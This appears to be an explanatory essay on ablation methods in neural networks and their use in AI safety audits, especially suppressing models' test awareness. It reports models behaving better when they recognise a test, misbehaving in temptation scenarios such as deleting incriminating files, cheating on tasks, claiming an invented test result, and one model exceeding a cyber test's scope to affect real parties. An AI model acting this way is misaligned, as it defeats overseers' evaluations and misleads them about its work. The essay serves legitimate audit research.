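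Single ablations therefore miss more than 99% of the damage. This comparison is essentially the one geneticists make, with the sign reversed because it measures damage instead of growth. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, which is how geneticists predict the growth of a double mutant.

Testing pairs would not have helped much. An experimenter could add the interaction within each pair to the prediction, then add any extra effect that appears in each set of three.

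| What the experimenter has measured | Predicted perplexity with all four masked |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 19.6 |
| Single neurons and pairs | 23.4 |
| Single neurons, pairs and sets of three | 38.3 |

Even after 14 of the 15 possible ablations, the prediction is too low by a factor of about 40,000.

Qin and colleagues' table fits redundancy better than their own interpretation of the collapse, which is that a tightly coupled circuit failed. If each neuron depended on the other three, losing one should disable the group, as losing one protein can disable a complex. Instead, any one of the four is enough to keep perplexity below 25. The neurons act like backups for one another, and the model fails only when it loses all four.

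One single-neuron ablation was even more misleading in the other model, Llama-3.2-3B. Masking one of its four critical neurons lowered perplexity from 13.47 to 13.44, which would suggest that the model performs slightly better without it. But when the other three were already masked, masking that neuron raised perplexity from 18.6 to about 387,000.

### Too many combinations to test

Nobody can find such groups by trying every combination. The number of ways to choose k units from n is n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!), which grows very quickly with k. For only 1,000 units, it gives:

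| Size of group | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 |

Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, which form about 10¹⁹ groups of four. Testing every group would take hundreds of millions of years at 1,000 tests per second. Yeast presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Geneticists have largely managed to test the 18 million or so pairs formed by its roughly 6,000 genes, but the same genes form about 54 trillion groups of four.

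Qin and colleagues avoid the search by testing only the top of a ranked list. The method finds a critical group only if all its members rank highly. It also returns just one group per model, so a model could have others. Testing every combination confirms that all four neurons matter in each of the two small models, but the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B may include some that contribute nothing.

Removing larger groups is another way to reduce the number of tests. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because removing one at a time often had a negligible effect, and because the joint damage was often greater than the sum of the single effects. If removing 100 units does no harm, an experimenter can usually skip testing smaller combinations of those units. The exception is when one removal hides the effect of another, as when removing all of neuron 0 hid the effect of cutting its connection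 to itself.

A harmless result also doesn't show whether combinations that include units outside the group are safe to remove. Suppose 1,000 units include one critical set of four, and an experimenter splits them at random into two groups of 500. All four land in the same group about one time in eight. The rest of the time, each group contains at least one of the four as a backup, so removing either group alone may look harmless even though removing both is fatal.

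A more reliable method starts with a group whose removal causes the collapse and restores its units one at a time. If the model is still broken after a unit returns, the unit stays restored. If the model recovers, the experimenter removes the unit again. Provided that removing more units never repairs the model, 1,000 tests reduce 1,000 units to a set in which every member is necessary for the collapse. A suitable starting group is hard to find. A random tenth of the units has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing all four members of a particular set, while a much larger group may break the model simply because so much is missing.

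### Averaging over many subsets

Shapley values give each unit a single score that takes combinations into account. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. An experimenter removes the units one by one in some order and records how much extra damage each removal does. A unit's Shapley value is its average extra damage over every possible order.

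The four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B can be removed in 24 different orders. In each order, the first three removals do little and the last adds about 11.1 to the loss. Each neuron comes last in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is about 11.1 ÷ 4, or 2.8, plus a small amount for the orders in which it comes earlier. The exact values range from 2.82 to 2.87, whereas removing each neuron alone had an effect of 0.011 to 0.031. Shapley values always add up to the damage from removing all the parts together, in this case 11.39, so the total includes the interaction.

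Exact values require testing every subset, which takes 16 tests for four units, 524,288 for the 19 neurons of the *Space Invaders* network, and more than 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 units. Researchers can make the calculation feasible by estimating the average from a random sample of orders. But in a random order of 1,000 units, the last member of a set of four comes up, on average, after about 800 removals. The model will probably have stopped working long before then, so removing the final backup adds little to the recorded damage. Limiting the test to orders that remove only a few units avoids this, but such orders seldom include all four members of the set.

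A Shapley value also does not identify which other units a unit interacts with. Four units that worked independently, each adding 2.85 to the loss when removed, would have almost the same Shapley values as the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. But removing one of the independent units would raise perplexity from 17.9 to about 310, whereas removing one of the real neurons raises it to 18.5 at most. An experimenter has to compare the single and joint ablations directly to tell these cases apart.

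## What can ablation show in a safety audit?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved very well in safety tests, but its outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception. If it did, the model might behave worse in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

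Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the company's tests of the model. In one experiment, researchers weakened the model's internal signs of test awareness and measured whether its behaviour got worse.

### Suppressing signs of test awareness

To find candidate features to suppress, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They then compared feature activations in an early version of the model and the final one, using scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. Features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activations had risen most during training.

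The researchers chose four features whose activations had risen and six others with themes such as fantasy or living in a simulation. They made four more patterns by subtracting one hidden state from another. For one pattern, they subtracted the hidden state after "The following is a real scenario" from the hidden state after "The following is a fictional scenario".

They suppressed these 14 patterns one at a time, by subtracting a fixed amount s (the suppression strength) of the pattern from the hidden state at every token. This is closely related to zero ablation, but zero ablation would remove the pattern entirely, whereas suppression reduces it from its original amount a to a − s.

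Here is an invented example with s = 5:

| Token | Intact model | After zero ablation | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an obvious test | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| From ordinary text | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Ablation erases the difference between the two tokens, while suppression keeps the difference of 3 and shifts both values away from "this is a test". In Li and Janson's terms, suppression is closer to spoofing than to deletion, so it needs good controls.

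The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model had a chance to do something wrong. In one, it could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when the system kept no log. More than 80% of the time, the intact model mentioned that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made it mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8% to 9% of scenarios, but for most patterns the rate was zero or between 1% (a single scenario) and 5%.

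As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the ten chosen ones. The model mentioned tests a little less often but still never misbehaved. This is evidence that the misbehaviour did not come just from disturbing the model, but ten is a small sample. Even if 26% of all features could cause misbehaviour when suppressed, a random ten would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

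The controls have two other weaknesses. The researchers chose the strength informally, by looking for the largest visible effects that did not garble the model's output. They also did not put the four subtracted patterns on the same scale as the features, so the random features are not a matched control for those four.

The effect varied between sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Intact model mentions a test | Intact model misbehaves | Misbehaves after suppression |
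|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the general scenarios and over 40% of the research scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than that even with its test awareness suppressed. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training, was more sensitive to suppression, which sometimes raised its rate of misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained some of the improvement during training, but that the model had also improved for other reasons.

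The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, which another AI model conducted from 50 starting prompts. Suppressing several of the patterns again led to more worrying behaviour, and the largest effects clearly exceeded those from suppressing random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

### What have audits done since?

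In 2025, Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the company used suppression again on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Overview*, a summary of the same system card, reports that about 29% of audit transcripts showed internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that test awareness had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

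Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, relies on reading internal states. The researchers used a tool that translates a hidden state into words, and an AI investigator looked for places where this description differed from what the model had written. The card's section on the model's internals describes no suppression experiment.

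In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively in test runs, although it had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions at the words reporting this result referred to an invented experiment.

A reading like this is evidence that an internal state is present, but the model might have written the same text without it. An experimenter has to change the state to find out whether the behaviour depends on it.

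This gap matters more for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A judge scored each of their audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for test awareness, where 6 or higher meant that the internal readings linked the awareness to a specific choice the model had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

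cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppression could help to provide one. An auditor could rerun the scenarios behind the 43% with the awareness suppressed, and count how many of the choices change and in which direction.

An outside test suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on a task where both sometimes cheated, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, it covers a single environment, and the added line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone can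 repeat it.

Outside evaluators have had less opportunity to test the internals themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Evidence about the models' internals therefore probably had little influence on their conclusion.

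This may change. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. If that access includes the models' internal states, METR could run its own ablations.

### When an ablation changes nothing

If an auditor ablates a unit and the model refuses dangerous requests as often as before, the unit may play no part in refusals. But another unit may have taken over its function, later layers may have compensated for its loss, or the test prompts may not have required the unit.

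The auditor can check each of these possibilities. If the unit was inactive on the test prompts, the test was uninformative, and the auditor can repeat it with different prompts. To look for repair, the auditor can record the outputs of later heads and neurons in the intact model, then hold them at those values while ablating the unit. If removing the unit now has a large effect, later layers were compensating. A backup is harder to rule out, because the auditor has to remove it together with the unit and may not know where it is.

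The financial-crime scenarios show how hard it is to interpret a lack of change. Anthropic took the result as a good sign because the model behaved well whether or not the researchers suppressed its test awareness. But the model may have had little awareness to suppress in those scenarios, since the intact model had mentioned tests in only 10% of them and suppression lowered that figure for only some of the patterns.

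The researchers also suppressed the patterns one at a time. If several patterns carry the same information, each could act as a backup for the others, much as any one of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B was enough to keep the model working. Suppressing several patterns together would be a stronger test, as long as the model still wrote coherently.

### When the whole model fails

An ablation might instead stop a model from both refusing dangerous requests and writing sentences. The unit is then necessary for nearly everything the model does, so the result shows nothing specific about refusals.

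Automatic scoring can hide such a failure. A model that writes only nonsense deletes no files, so it would get a perfect score on the temptation scenarios. On a test that counts refusals, the same model would score zero and appear dangerous. Auditors should therefore measure general abilities alongside the safety behaviour. They should not rely on perplexity alone, because a model can fail every benchmark while its perplexity rises only slightly.

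Discarding garbled responses also affects the result. Anthropic used a classifier to find them and left them out of its analysis. Suppose an ablation garbles 40 of 100 responses and the model misbehaves in 5 of the other 60. The model then misbehaves in 5% of all responses but 8.3% of the readable ones. An auditor should report both figures and how many responses the control ablations garbled.

A unit that the whole model needs may still have a special connection to safety. Gradually weakening the unit, instead of removing it, can help reveal this if refusals disappear before other abilities do.

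### When one behaviour changes

Ablation is most informative when it changes the safety behaviour but not other abilities, and similar random ablations do not change that behaviour. An auditor can measure this effect much as Li and Subramani do for circuits, by subtracting the average change after matched random ablations from the change after the chosen one. For the most effective patterns in Sonnet 4.5, the difference is 8 or 9 percentage points, because the average change after random ablations was zero. The auditor should repeat the calculation for unrelated abilities, where the difference should be close to zero.

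Some research has also found that safety behaviour can depend on a small part of a model. But even a clear and specific effect can have more than one explanation.

The intervention may have weakened the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the model with suppressed test awareness deleted them without first discussing the decision. Anthropic notes that this is unusual when the model misbehaves without intervention. The researchers suggest that the model may have started taking every available action, or may have been reasoning less well. An auditor could test this by giving the model harmless scenarios that offer an obviously foolish action. If the model takes that action, the change is not specific to ethics.

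The pattern may also represent something broader than its label suggests. One of the most effective features was labelled "fake or suspicious content", and it made words such as "fraud" more likely. Suppressing it might make a model less likely to recognise a test, but also less alert to wrongdoing within the scenario, and either change could lead it to misbehave. The researchers considered a similar possibility, that their patterns mixed test awareness with ethics, and judged it unlikely but could not rule it out. The patterns built from pairs of prompts weaken this concern, because those prompts did not mention good or bad conduct.

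It is also unclear how much the patterns matter when nobody is interfering with them. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, ten for each scenario. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features that had risen during training predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The suppression experiment is evidence that these patterns can affect behaviour, but it does not establish that they explain most of the model's good behaviour in tests.

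A specific effect also doesn't reveal a motive. A model might behave better in tests because it is hiding something or, as Anthropic points out, because recognising a test reminds it of its ethical principles. Suppressing that recognition would produce the same result in either case.

### How much can random tests rule out?

Auditors cannot test every combination of units, so they might test a random sample. Suppose an auditor picks 300 pairs at random from 1,000 units, ablates each pair, and sees no effect on the behaviour. If a share p of all pairs would have an effect, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

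(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of pairs have an effect.

But 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs, and 1% of those is nearly 5,000. If only one pair is decisive, the 300 tests have a 0.06% chance of including it (300 ÷ 499,500). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 474,500 tests. The sample is therefore good evidence that the behaviour will survive most random faults of this size, but it does very little to rule out a rare, decisive combination.

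Removing larger groups of units covers more combinations. The table gives the chance that at least one of 300 random groups contains every member of a particular critical set.

| Units removed per test | Chance of including a critical pair | Chance of including a critical set of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 95% | 2.8% |

Removing a random tenth of the units in each of 300 separate trials would therefore probably remove both units of the critical pair together at least once. Such a trial can reveal the pair only if the model can lose 100 units and still function, and if removing the other 98 does not hide the pair's effect. Even then, the trials would miss most critical sets of four.

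The responses collected after each ablation are a sample too. If an ablation causes misbehaviour in 1% of cases, 100 independent responses would contain no misbehaviour about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic describes a similar problem with ordinary safety tests, where a model that misbehaves very rarely could pass a test of fixed size and still do harm once it handles far more requests.

Larger tests would help, but each ablation must be tested separately. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 investigations, each usually containing many conversations. Repeating that audit for 300 ablations would take more than 1.2 million investigations. With 100 short prompts per ablation, the auditor would need only 30,000 responses but would miss many small effects.

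### What does ranking by degree add?

Ranking units by degree takes little compute and can help an auditor decide what to test first. The 50 units with the highest degree form 1,225 pairs, few enough to test them all. However, the auditor will miss the decisive pair if either of its units ranks 51st or lower.

In yeast, the top 5% of proteins by degree contained only about 12% of the essential ones. If degree predicted a model's critical units equally well, and the two members of the pair ranked independently, both would be in the top 50 only about 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). That is nearly six times as often as if the 50 units were chosen at random.

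The odds could be better in a correlation graph, because units that back each other up often carry similar signals, so they may have similar degrees and appear on the list together. But the direct tests of hubs in language models measured general accuracy, mostly on exam questions. A ranking that finds the units important for general performance may be poor at finding those that matter only for refusals.

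Testing the hubs first also changes what the auditor can conclude from finding nothing. The 1% limit applies only to a random sample. If all 300 tests involve hubs, they provide no such limit for the other units, so an auditor who finds no effect among the hubs still has reason to keep testing. The auditor could instead run 200 tests on hubs and 100 on random pairs. If none had an effect, the random tests would put the share of effective pairs below about 3%, and the hub tests would add information about the units where the auditor most expected trouble.

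### Why use ablation at all?

One well-controlled ablation can show that a behaviour depends on some part of a model, but no practical number of failed ablations can show that it doesn't. Ablation is therefore much better at finding problems than at certifying that none exist. Ordinary tests have the same limitation, but ablation can answer some questions that they can't.

A 2026 dispute is a good example. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was told to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious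 Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested.

Both explanations predict that the newer models will behave well in tests like this one, so running more of them would not settle the question. Suppressing test awareness could help distinguish the explanations. If the models then behaved worse, and random suppression had no such effect, awareness would explain at least part of the improvement. If their behaviour stayed the same with the awareness demonstrably gone, better training would be the more likely explanation. More realistic tests would also help, and Anthropic considers them necessary in any case, since even a perfect understanding of a model in artificial tests may not predict what it does in real use.

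### A defensible protocol

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. An auditor should therefore write down the behaviour, the prompts, the measure, the strength of the intervention and the size of effect that would count as evidence before running any ablation. If the auditor needs to tune the strength, they should use prompts that will not appear in the final test.

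The auditor should then check that the procedure can detect a known dependence. Hua describes a project that trained models to act differently in tests, and the auditor could use such models for this check. If suppressing test awareness does not change the behaviour of a model trained to rely on it, the same result in the audited model is very weak evidence that the audited model does not rely on test awareness.

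For each ablation, the auditor should use at least two replacement values, such as the mean and the output from another input, to catch damage caused by the replacement itself. The random controls should match the chosen units in type, layer and activation size, and ablating them should disturb the hidden state by the same amount. The auditor should use far more than ten controls. If none of 60 random controls has an effect, probably fewer than 5% of such units would.

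An auditor can reasonably start with single ablations, but should also remove units together, beginning with those that carry similar signals or respond to the same prompts. Some joint ablations should be random, so that the results support a limit like the one above. The prompts should include different languages, long conversations, tool-use tasks, and harmless requests that would reveal general damage.

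With this many tests, some effects will appear by chance, so the auditor should retest each apparent effect on new prompts and report how many recur.

The final report should state how much of the model the tests covered. For example, an auditor might report ablating 300 random pairs from 1,000 features in one layer, with two replacement values and 100 prompts each, and finding no pair that raised misbehaviour above 5%. A reader could then infer that pairs with an effect that large on those prompts are probably uncommon in that layer. The reader would also know that the auditor had not tested other layers, larger groups or the remaining 499,200 pairs.
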